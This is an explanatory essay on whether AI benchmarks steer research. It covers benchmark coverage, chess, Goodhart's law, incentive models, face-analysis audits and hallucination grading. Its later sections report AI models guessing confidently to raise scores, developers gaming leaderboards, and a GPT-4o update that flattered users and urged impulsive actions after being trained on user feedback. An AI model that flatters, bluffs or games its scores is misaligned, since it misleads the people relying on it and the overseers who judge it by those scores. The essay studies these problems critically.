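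The tasks turned out to be overwhelmingly in the category "computer and mathematical", which has 7.6% of American jobs. Several other kinds of work are mostly digital too, but benchmarks nearly ignore them:

| Kind of work | Share that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The pattern for skills is similar. Agent benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers, and rarely test interacting with other people, although nearly every job involves it.

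The two distributions need not match exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that software can do tasks in many other fields, so an agent that learns to program also becomes more useful to an accountant or an engineer. The number of jobs is also only a rough guide to where better tools would do the most good. Even so, 0.3% of the attention seems too small a share for law, and Wang and colleagues add that tests of general programming miss much of what is particular to other fields.

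The computing category also seems to be broader than ordinary programming. The eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues list under software engineering supply only about a quarter of the sampled tasks. For computing to dominate as they describe, GPT-5 must have classified many of the scientific, office and web tasks as computing too. Some of these are borderline. One of their examples, a request to build a music recommendation system, could count as media work or as computing. Tasks could also belong to several categories, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

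A bigger limitation is that the number of tasks in a benchmark doesn't measure how much work people do on it. SWE-bench counts the same as an obscure benchmark of equal size, though laboratories compete on SWE-bench and may ignore the other. Counting tasks probably understates the emphasis on software, since coding benchmarks are among the most watched, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

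They think that benchmark designers favour software because the instructions are easy to write down and a program can check the result. This is plausible, and it fits the pattern among the grand challenges, where AI did best when attempts were quick and cheap. But the preference could also come from AI researchers' own skills and needs. Researchers are programmers, so they know what a realistic programming task looks like and can tell when an answer is wrong. They also want agents that help with their own work. If few people were trying to build an agent for managers, few would write a test for one, and the lack of benchmarks would be a result of researchers' priorities, not the cause.

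Benchmark designers can cover more kinds of work when they set out to do so. GDPval, a set of 220 tasks from OpenAI that imitate professional work, covers 47.8% of the work categories in the study, whereas SWE-bench covers 13%. A next step would be to check whether agents improved faster at legal or managerial work after GDPval appeared than before. Wang and colleagues could not test this because they measured at only one point in time.

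### What chess did to research

Chess is the oldest case in which people have accused a contest of displacing the science it was meant to serve. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. The idea was that chess is simple enough to study closely and complicated enough to teach researchers something about thinking in general. John McCarthy liked the comparison, but in *AI as Sport*, published in *Science* in 1997 shortly after Deep Blue's victory, he complained that competition and commerce had taken precedence over the science in computer chess, as if geneticists had spent the decades after 1910 breeding fruit flies for races.

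In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argues that chess affected AI much as the fruit fly affected genetics, especially in the 1970s. Geneticists chose the fruit fly for convenience, and the choice then affected which questions they could ask. Some early chess programs tried to play as people do, by considering only a few promising moves. Others examined every move to a fixed depth and assumed that each player would choose the best one available. Annual tournaments between programs began in 1970, and programs using the second approach kept winning as computers got faster. In 1973 the leading program, developed at Northwestern University, switched from selecting moves to examining all of them. Research on how people choose moves did not help anyone win, and most chess programmers lost interest in it.

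This is better evidence of cause than the counts of datasets, because we can see people change their methods in response to results. But it is mostly evidence about their methods, not their choice of problem. The people who entered tournaments had already decided to work on chess, and there were never many of them. In the same decades, other AI researchers built expert systems and worked on language and vision.

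It is also hard to say what the science lost. Perhaps more patient work on human-like play would have produced ideas useful elsewhere, as McCarthy believed. Or perhaps it would have produced weak chess programs and little insight, in which case the tournaments saved researchers some time. Many of the programmers wanted to build a machine that could beat people at chess, and they might not have turned to psychology even without tournaments.

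### One method for many problems

Koch and Peterson make a similar argument about the whole of AI after 2012, when research came to center on neural networks. To measure this "monoculture", they searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches.

They describe the growth of neural networks as having come "at the expense of other research trajectories". The other methods' share of the field did shrink, but the number of papers on them did not fall, so it seems that most of their supporters kept working on them and newcomers went elsewhere. The keyword search also doesn't distinguish papers that advance a method from those that merely mention it.

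Their explanation of why newcomers went to neural networks is partly about careers. If reviewers judge a contribution by whether it sets a record, the safest plan is to take the method that holds the record and change it slightly. A researcher with a very different idea has to make it work and then beat a method that many people have spent years tuning. This is a believable account of how benchmarks could make a field conservative, and it comes from people who were in a position to know. However, interviews are better evidence that researchers felt this pressure than of how much it changed their work.

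The timing makes it hard to explain the shift to neural networks by benchmarks alone. AI researchers had been competing on benchmarks since the late 1980s, and for about 25 years several families of methods flourished side by side. By Koch and Peterson's own account, each had its turn in fashion: decision trees and Bayesian networks in the early 1990s, then support vector machines (a method that looks for the widest gap between two classes of examples), then newer Bayesian methods in the 2000s. Around 2012, researchers gained access to huge datasets and fast graphics cards, which helped neural networks much more than rival methods. Benchmarks did not create that advantage, but they may have turned it into a rush toward neural networks.

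*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a more recent preprint on the same history, describes benchmarks and neural networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks were unusually accurate. Nobody could explain how the networks worked, which made it harder to judge them by anything except their scores, so the field came to depend on benchmarks even more. If that is right, asking which came first is not very useful, and one cannot infer the effect of benchmarks from the growth of neural networks.

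The monoculture is one of methods rather than problems, which also makes it hard to use as evidence that benchmarks determine what researchers work on. The same kind of network now transcribes speech, translates, predicts the structure of proteins and plays Go, so a field can settle on one method while applying it to a growing range of problems. The method does restrict the choice of problem somewhat, because it works best where there is a lot of data, but it would do so even without leaderboards.

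### Ideas that may have been lost

A benchmark might do most of its harm by discouraging work that nobody then hears about. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that this harm is serious. Ideas often turn out to be valuable for something their inventors never had in mind. For example, biologists' software for outlining cells in images later became the core of programs that generate pictures. Lotfi and colleagues think that a field that judges everything by today's scores will abandon too many such ideas before anyone finds these uses.

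Lotfi and colleagues give machine translation as an example. Researchers had tried neural networks for this by 1997, but statistical methods scored better and dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation and eventually helped to establish it. They think benchmarks delayed it, because a new approach had to match a mature one at the first attempt. They may be right, but the computers of 1997 were far too slow for the networks that eventually succeeded, so most of the delay would probably have happened anyway.

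Their example of generative adversarial networks arguably supports the opposite conclusion. These are pairs of networks in which one produces fake images and the other tries to spot them. The 2014 paper that introduced them explicitly did not claim better results than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. So at least in 2014, a paper could succeed at a leading conference without claiming to beat existing methods.

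Cases like these include only ideas that survived. To draw a conclusion from them, we would need to know how many good ideas did not, and nobody has a list. Lotfi and colleagues also write that recent analyses "confirm that benchmarks steer agendas", but the studies they cite are mainly about saturation, unfair leaderboards and whether tests measure what they are meant to. None of these studies measures what researchers would have done without the benchmarks.

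### Computing costs, company money and success

There are at least three other reasons why AI research might have narrowed, and each of them would have some effect without benchmarks.

The cost of computing is the simplest reason researchers keep to established methods. When the best results need thousands of processors, most researchers can't afford to try something fundamentally different at full scale, so they adapt models that a large company has already trained. Several people in industry told Koch and Peterson that scaling up a known method is also the safer investment. A scientist at Apple called it the "path of least resistance", because more data and computation reliably improve the scores, while a new idea may not work.

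Company money is another influence on what researchers work on. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Klinger and colleagues studied the range of topics in AI papers in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). According to Lotfi and colleagues' summary of that study, research has come to focus on narrower themes, and work involving companies is less diverse than academic work but more influential. Companies also specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing. This evidence is about topics, so it is more relevant to the question than a count of datasets. But companies would have commercial reasons to concentrate on a few topics even without benchmarks.

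Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied who sets benchmark records by linking about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the papers and institutions behind them. Groups that spanned several institutions, mixed different kinds of organisation and kept working for a long time were the most likely to improve on the best score. This would be expected if records require money and staff, though such groups may also just be better at research. We can't tell from this study whether benchmarks drew these groups to their problems, because the data leave out researchers who ignore benchmarks. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending the results beyond the popular benchmarks they selected.

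The third explanation is that researchers converged on neural networks because neural networks work. Chemists don't regard their shared acceptance of the periodic table as a monoculture to complain about. If one method is better at most tasks, a field that keeps giving equal effort to all the alternatives wastes much of that effort. This probably explains much of the convergence after 2012, but "works" here mostly means "scores well on benchmarks". If the tests had given more weight to learning from few examples, or to being understandable, a different method might have done best, or at least researchers might have kept working on more of the alternatives.

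These explanations are hard to separate because money influences research partly through benchmarks. A company that wants progress on a problem can publish a dataset and let academics compete on it for free, and many companies have done so. The benchmark then directs researchers' work, but it exists because of the company's priorities. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues more generally that scores cannot explain why a field picked one benchmark over another. Somebody has to decide that a task is worth measuring, and that decision may matter more than the leaderboard results that follow.

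On this evidence, benchmarks have a fairly strong influence on which datasets and methods researchers use. They probably also influence which problems researchers take up, but none of these studies separates that effect from the influence of funders.

### Do laboratories train for the tests?

Scores affect how researchers spend their days. Campolo reports the linguist Mark Liberman's observation that researchers who had at first resented formal evaluation were soon testing their own systems as often as they could. Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it "addictive". Researchers who can get a clear answer within minutes have a reason to prefer problems that offer one.

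This would matter most at the laboratories that build today's largest models, which choose the large numbers of practice tasks they train models on. If they choose tasks that resemble well-known benchmarks, their models will get less practice at whatever the benchmarks leave out. Wang and colleagues state as background that benchmarks shape the tasks agents are trained on, but they do not test this. Outsiders can hardly check it, because laboratories seldom publish their training tasks.

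Some indirect evidence suggests that benchmarks shape how models are trained. Academic researchers have openly built training data to match a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that undisclosed private testing by a handful of companies had distorted the rankings on a public leaderboard. Companies that go to such trouble over a ranking presumably also consider it when they plan training. But picking the version of a model that scores best is much easier than changing what the model learns, so the study does not show that companies train their models to suit the leaderboard.

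The contamination in SWE-bench doesn't show whether benchmarks decide what researchers work on either, because a company that trains on most of the world's public code will pick up some of the answers unintentionally. Heavy training on bug fixes wouldn't prove much, since a laboratory's customers want bugs fixed. Training on a task that appears in benchmarks but that customers rarely need would be stronger evidence. If a laboratory published a list of its training tasks and when it added each one, anyone could see whether it tends to add new tasks soon after new benchmarks appear.

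## Why would a measured target draw effort away from unmeasured aims?

Economists developed the theory that a measured target can pull effort away from other aims while trying to explain how firms pay people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employees get a fixed wage even when their employer could measure their output and pay them for it. They answered that most jobs consist of several tasks, and that rewarding one task changes how much attention the others get. AI100 borrowed this answer for its claim about benchmarks.

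### One worker and two tasks

One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. A school wants its teachers to teach basic skills, which standardised tests measure, and also to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which nobody can measure well. The model goes through this in steps:

1. A teacher divides her effort between the two tasks. The more she puts into one, the more costly (tiring, say) it becomes to put anything into the other.
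2. The school sees only a test score, which reflects her effort on basic skills plus some random error.
3. The school pays her a fixed wage, and perhaps a bonus in proportion to the score.
4. Without a bonus she still does some work, because people enjoy working up to a point. She doesn't mind how she divides that work, so she follows the school's wishes.
5. With a bonus, an hour on basic skills earns her money and an hour on curiosity earns nothing. If the hours are otherwise interchangeable to her, she spends them all on basic skills.

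If the untested part of the job is essential, the school does best to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom prove this for a similar case, a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail the client can't measure. The result holds even if the client can measure the other task perfectly.

They also have a formula for less extreme cases. If the test has no random error, the best bonus for each extra unit of effort on basic skills is

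B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that task. For each unit of effort the teacher adds on basic skills, she drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units on the unmeasured task. So the school should pay her the value of the added effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces.

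Suppose a unit of effort on basic skills and a unit on unmeasured aims are each worth 1. If an extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on unmeasured aims, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero. But the two tasks might help each other, for example because students who read well are easier to interest in ideas. If an extra unit on basic skills adds half a unit on unmeasured aims, the best bonus is 1.5, and the school should reward test scores more than basic skills alone would justify.

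The model assumes that a single employer sets the rewards, that pay rises in a straight line with the score, and that the worker does some unmeasured work for no extra pay. On these assumptions, Holmström and Milgrom advise weak rewards for any task that competes with important work that is hard to measure. They also advise splitting the job where possible, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for a flatter wage. They concede that this often isn't possible, since a factory can't get speed from one worker and care from another when both go into the same product.

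### A worked example with a researcher

In an invented example, a researcher has 100 days to work on a system. She spends m days raising its benchmark score and u days on qualities the benchmark doesn't measure, such as making the system easy to understand. The value of her work is 2√(mu), so the system is worthless if she entirely neglects either one.

With no reward for the score, her best split is 50/50, which is worth 100. At that point, one more day on either task would add 1 to the value. If she also gets a reward of 1.5 for each day she spends on the score, she maximises 2√(mu) + 1.5m, the value of her work plus the reward. At the 50/50 split, another day on the score now brings her 2.5 and another day on everything else brings her 1, so she moves days to the score.

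She stops at an 80/20 split between the score and the unmeasured qualities. At that point, another day on the score would add 0.5 to the value of her work and earn a reward of 1.5, for a total of 2. Another day on the unmeasured qualities would also add 2. Her effort on the score has risen by 60%, but the value of her work has fallen to 80.

But a contest may also attract more people. If it brings the total to 150 days with the same split, the value is 120, which is more than before the contest. The break-even point is 125 days.

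| Situation | Days on the score | Days on unmeasured qualities | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days, no reward | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 days, reward of 0.5 | 62 | 38 | 97 |
| 100 days, reward of 1.5 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 125 days, reward of 1.5 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 150 days, reward of 1.5 | 120 | 30 | 120 |

The row with the smaller reward shows why weak incentives are fairly safe. A third of the reward does less than a sixth of the damage, because the researcher starts from a split where both kinds of work are about equally useful, so moving the first few days does little harm.

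The extra 50 days may come from other research. If each would have produced a value of 1 there, science loses 50 to gain 20. The extra days are a clear gain only if the people would otherwise have done something less useful. Even with 150 days, the unmeasured qualities get 30 days of work instead of 50. Restoring the original 50 would take 250 days, so the break-even point of 125 is not enough for someone who cares about one of those qualities, such as safety, for its own sake.

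The example also starts from the ideal split, so any reward that shifts the researcher's effort lowers the value. If she had started at 20/80, a reward that moved her to 50/50 would have raised the value from 80 to 100. AI research in the 1960s and 1970s was arguably in that position, with many ideas and toy demonstrations but little evidence that anything worked.

So the model predicts harm only under certain conditions:

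- The score leaves out something that matters.
- Work on the score takes effort away from what it leaves out, and doesn't improve it as a side effect.
- Researchers weren't already giving too little attention to what the score measures.
- The reward is large compared with how much researchers care about the rest.
- Nobody else takes over the neglected work.
- The contest doesn't attract enough extra effort to make up for the worse split.

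### Goodhart's law

People often express the worry about benchmarks as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces this wording to Strathern in 1997. The economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower claim in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

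Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which can occur together.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart, in which a score is true quality plus some luck, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The same problem can occur on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and released only the best. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring one will score about 15 points too high on average.

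Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score tracks quality over the usual range but not at the extremes. This probably happened with SWE-bench Verified. When models were solving 20% or 50% of the problems, a higher score mostly meant better programming. Once most of the unsolved problems were flawed, further gains depended increasingly on guessing what the hidden tests check or remembering the answers.

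In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the score without changing the quality it is meant to measure, as when a teacher alters the grades. Contamination can do this. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English language models, reports that contamination raises scores and may reduce the model's general ability somewhat. Less obviously, a teacher who trains students in test-taking may raise their scores on two different tests, making each score a worse guide to the other. A laboratory that drills a model on multiple-choice questions could do the same to a whole family of benchmarks.

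Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different aims from the person who chose the measure. In French-colonial Hanoi, the government paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A company can similarly pursue a high rank instead of the ability the rank should reflect, or try to influence the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, from a theoretical model, that companies will push for benchmarks that favour their own strengths, and push harder when more depends on the scores.

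It may be hard to game a ranking optimally, but this offers little protection in practice, because a company doesn't need the most efficient way to reach the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proves that for two common ways of combining scores from many tasks, choosing which tasks to train for is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

The four categories are somewhat loose. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version, objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the regressional kind isn't what the original law was about. The second objection seems right. If scores contain ordinary random error, the model with the highest score is still the best bet, though it turns out worse than its score suggests. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that pushing a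 measure too far can either make it useless for the real goal or do harm, depending on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If such gaps are common enough, the most extreme scores tend to come from them, for example from a model that has found a flaw in the scoring program.

Goodhart's law and the multitask model describe different problems. Goodhart's law is about a measure that stops being accurate. In the multitask model, the measure can stay accurate, because the teacher's students really do get better at basic skills, but they lose something the test never covered. The first problem can also occur without the second. A company that publishes the luckiest of ten versions misleads people about its model without changing what anyone works on.

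### How effort shifts

A measured target can draw effort away from other aims through individual incentives, which is the route Holmström and Milgrom had in mind. Researchers want publications and companies want customers, so both put more work into whatever brings them. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) applies the idea to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants in its model divide their effort between creative work, which the organiser wants, and mechanical work, which only raises the score. AI tools have made the mechanical work easy, and contestants do too much of it.

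Competition can make this worse. *Gaperon* models contamination as a game in which a developer gains by training on more test data than its rivals. If all developers contaminate their models equally, nobody's rank improves, but all the models lose some general ability and all the developers risk getting caught.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multitask model to AI benchmarks. A designer decides how much each question counts, and a laboratory then decides what kind of training to pay for. For a single question, the best weight is xw/(x + rs), where w is the question's value to society, x is how easily the laboratory can improve on it, s is the randomness in the results and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. If randomness is negligible, the question should count for its full value, and if rs is as large as x, it should count for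 half that value.

They then estimated the cost of improving a small model on thousands of real benchmark questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest method for half of them. Pretraining, the long initial training on bulk text, was cheapest for only 14%, and improving on those typically cost 29 times as much. A benchmark that counts every question equally would therefore encourage laboratories to work on what fine-tuning can fix.

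Haupt and colleagues predicted this from estimated costs and did not observe what laboratories do. Their models are also several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones. Their theory represents society's interests only through benchmark questions, so it explains how a test can give questions the wrong weights but explains little about qualities that no question covers.

Selection can shift a field even if no researcher responds to incentives. Suppose half of all groups pursue benchmark scores, conferences accept 30% of those groups' papers and 20% of other groups' papers, and groups train new researchers in proportion to their accepted papers. The share of score-focused groups would grow from 50% to 60% in one generation and 69% in the next, without anyone changing their mind about what matters. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this sort of evolutionary selection, in which each generation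 comes from the survivors of the last. Asking individual researchers to care more about unmeasured qualities would not stop it, because reviewers would still reject more papers from those who did.

A field also builds up tools for its established tests. Someone who works on a well-known benchmark can download the data, the scoring program and the code of earlier entrants, while someone who studies an unmeasured quality may have to spend months working out how to observe it. Progress on the score therefore takes less effort, even if nobody rewards it. In the worked example, suppose that shared tools double what a day on the score achieves. Without a reward, the researcher still divides her time 50/50, and the value of her work rises from 100 to 141. With the same reward for each unit of progress on the score, the split becomes 86/14 and the value is 97. The tools are useful in both cases,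 but they also increase the reward's effect on how she divides her time. They would remain after a conference stopped rewarding records, so the shift might be slow to reverse.

### Does the model fit science?

Unlike a teacher with one employer, researchers can change fields, and some move to problems that have no standard score. AI100 reports an "explosion of interest" in fair and unbiased algorithms in the five years before 2021, and a conference on the subject began in 2018. Many researchers cared about something that accuracy scores left out, and benchmarks didn't stop them from working on it. We can't tell from this how many more would have joined them if accuracy had counted for less.

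Science can also divide the labour, as Holmström and Milgrom recommend. Some groups can pursue scores while others study what the scores miss, and a field can arrange this more easily than a school can with one teacher. This works only if the latter groups can get jobs and publish without setting records. It also fails for qualities that depend on how a company builds its model, since outsiders can study those qualities but can't build them into the model.

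Researchers and companies face many targets, because funders, conferences and customers want different things. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied developers competing in several categories at once. In their theory, developers with similar costs end up with similar models, but if one company finds it cheaper to improve at coding and another at writing, they can end up with different strengths under a shared ranking.

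They compared this with ratings from Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, between March 2024 and September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next models gained about 4.8 more points in that category. But some developers kept their relative strengths throughout, as Cohere did in creative writing. The gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026.

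This fits the idea that developers work on their measured weaknesses, and it counts against the fear that one leaderboard makes all models alike. Raman and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the leaderboard caused any of this, and a company might fix its model's weak coding because customers complained. The study also covers only measured categories, so it can't show whether developers took the effort from unmeasured work.

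The condition most likely to fail in AI is that work on the score takes effort away from everything else. General improvements to a language model can improve many abilities at once, as GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test suggests. The tasks may then be what Holmström and Milgrom call complements, so that rewarding the score also improves the unmeasured qualities. But this may be true of only some qualities. Better pretraining may improve a model's grammar, reasoning and conversation together, while drilling the model on the format of one test may improve nothing else. Rewarding the score could make a model more or less honest, depending on whether the people who score the answers can tell when it is bluffing.

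## Has optimising for scores made systems serve people worse?

The multitask model predicts harm only when several conditions hold, so only actual cases can show whether measured targets have made AI systems worse for people. In a convincing case, somebody works to raise a score and the system serves people worse as a result. The causal link is usually the hardest part to establish, because companies rarely publish how they train their models, and a system can also fail people because nobody thought to check how it treated them.

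### Face analysis

The Stanford panel's example comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. They wanted to compare errors for each combination of sex and skin colour, but the existing benchmarks had too few dark-skinned women. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity. In Adience, a benchmark made for gender classification, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

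So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all had many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the study counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". These are the error rates from 2017:

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
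|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" labels that are wrong. But its other figures add up only if the error rate is the share of each group that the program misclassified.)

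A single accuracy figure hides these differences, especially when the benchmark includes few people from the group with the highest error rate. If the programs had the same error rates within each group but were tested on photographs with IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error rate would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's about 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

Poor photographs could explain some of the errors, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. But the South African portraits were of good quality and included people of every skin type. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in those portraits, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru add that the cause may be face shapes or ways of presenting gender that go together with darker skin and were rare in the training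 photographs, rather than skin colour itself.

It is much less clear that the pursuit of a score caused any of this. AI100 blames a "blind spot" in research that aimed only to improve accuracy on available datasets. But none of the three companies reported a score on an existing gender benchmark in its documentation, or said what data it had trained on. Their engineers may have tuned the programs to a skewed benchmark, or may have used whatever photographs they had and never looked at the results for different groups. The study also measured errors on portraits, not how those errors affected people. It notes that American police face-recognition networks cover at least 117 million people, but identifying a suspect is a different task from guessing someone's sex.

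The follow-up is good evidence that a harm can shrink once somebody measures it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that the first audit, and not only progress across the field, helped improve the audited companies' programs. It isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and the audited companies could have tuned their programs to the test's set of faces, which was available to download.

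The improvement did not extend to all face technology. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face recognition programs. In many of them, false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, although some of the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender classifier.

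### Confident guessing

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research with court cases that a model had invented.

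Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing instead of answering "I don't know" because of how benchmarks grade answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

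They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and declining otherwise. For a model that is 30% sure, the results are:

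| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the usual grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives 2 as the cost at a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

The grading rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose each model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 30% chance of getting each of the rest right. The first leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 12 of them right and scores about 72. If each wrong answer cost a point, the second model would lose about 28 points and score about 44, below the first model's 60.

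To explain a research paper to a general audience, OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

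Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, though perhaps less than it would give an answer with made-up details. They want to change the grading on the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination, since a model that did well on those tests by declining to answer would still lose marks on all the others. Several school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing.

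The arithmetic is right, but it only shows how a model should behave to get the highest score. It doesn't show that developers train their models towards these scores, or that a model that guesses on a test will also guess when a lawyer asks it for a precedent. Students who guess on multiple-choice exams don't usually make up answers when their friends ask them questions. The proposed remedy also works only if models can adjust to the scoring rule stated in the question. If they can, they could learn to guess on tests and admit ignorance elsewhere.

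Grading can explain why later training hasn't removed hallucinations, but not where they come from. The same paper proves that models will make some false statements after pretraining even if the training text contains no errors. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, but for some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, there is no pattern from which to learn the difference. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

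Chatbots may guess for reasons other than benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reward models, programs that stand in for human raters during training, which may favour a confident and detailed answer over a correct one. Companies may also worry that customers will leave a chatbot that keeps saying it doesn't know. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so the pressure from benchmarks cannot be overwhelming.

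Grading has slowly started to change. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes a widely cited ranking of models, introduced AA-Omniscience, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines to answer. Two months later the company made this test part of its main index, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. Other researchers are working on ways to reward models for declining at the right time, as in *I-CALM* (2026) and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). But nobody seems to have shown that changing how benchmarks grade has led models to invent fewer answers in ordinary use.

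### Flattery

The best-documented case of a company raising a score and getting a worse product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of truth or their own interests. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

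The cause seems to lie in the last stage of training, when a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

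OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well in offline tests, which run it on prepared questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly concerned people who set out to do harm. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the offline and A/B results.

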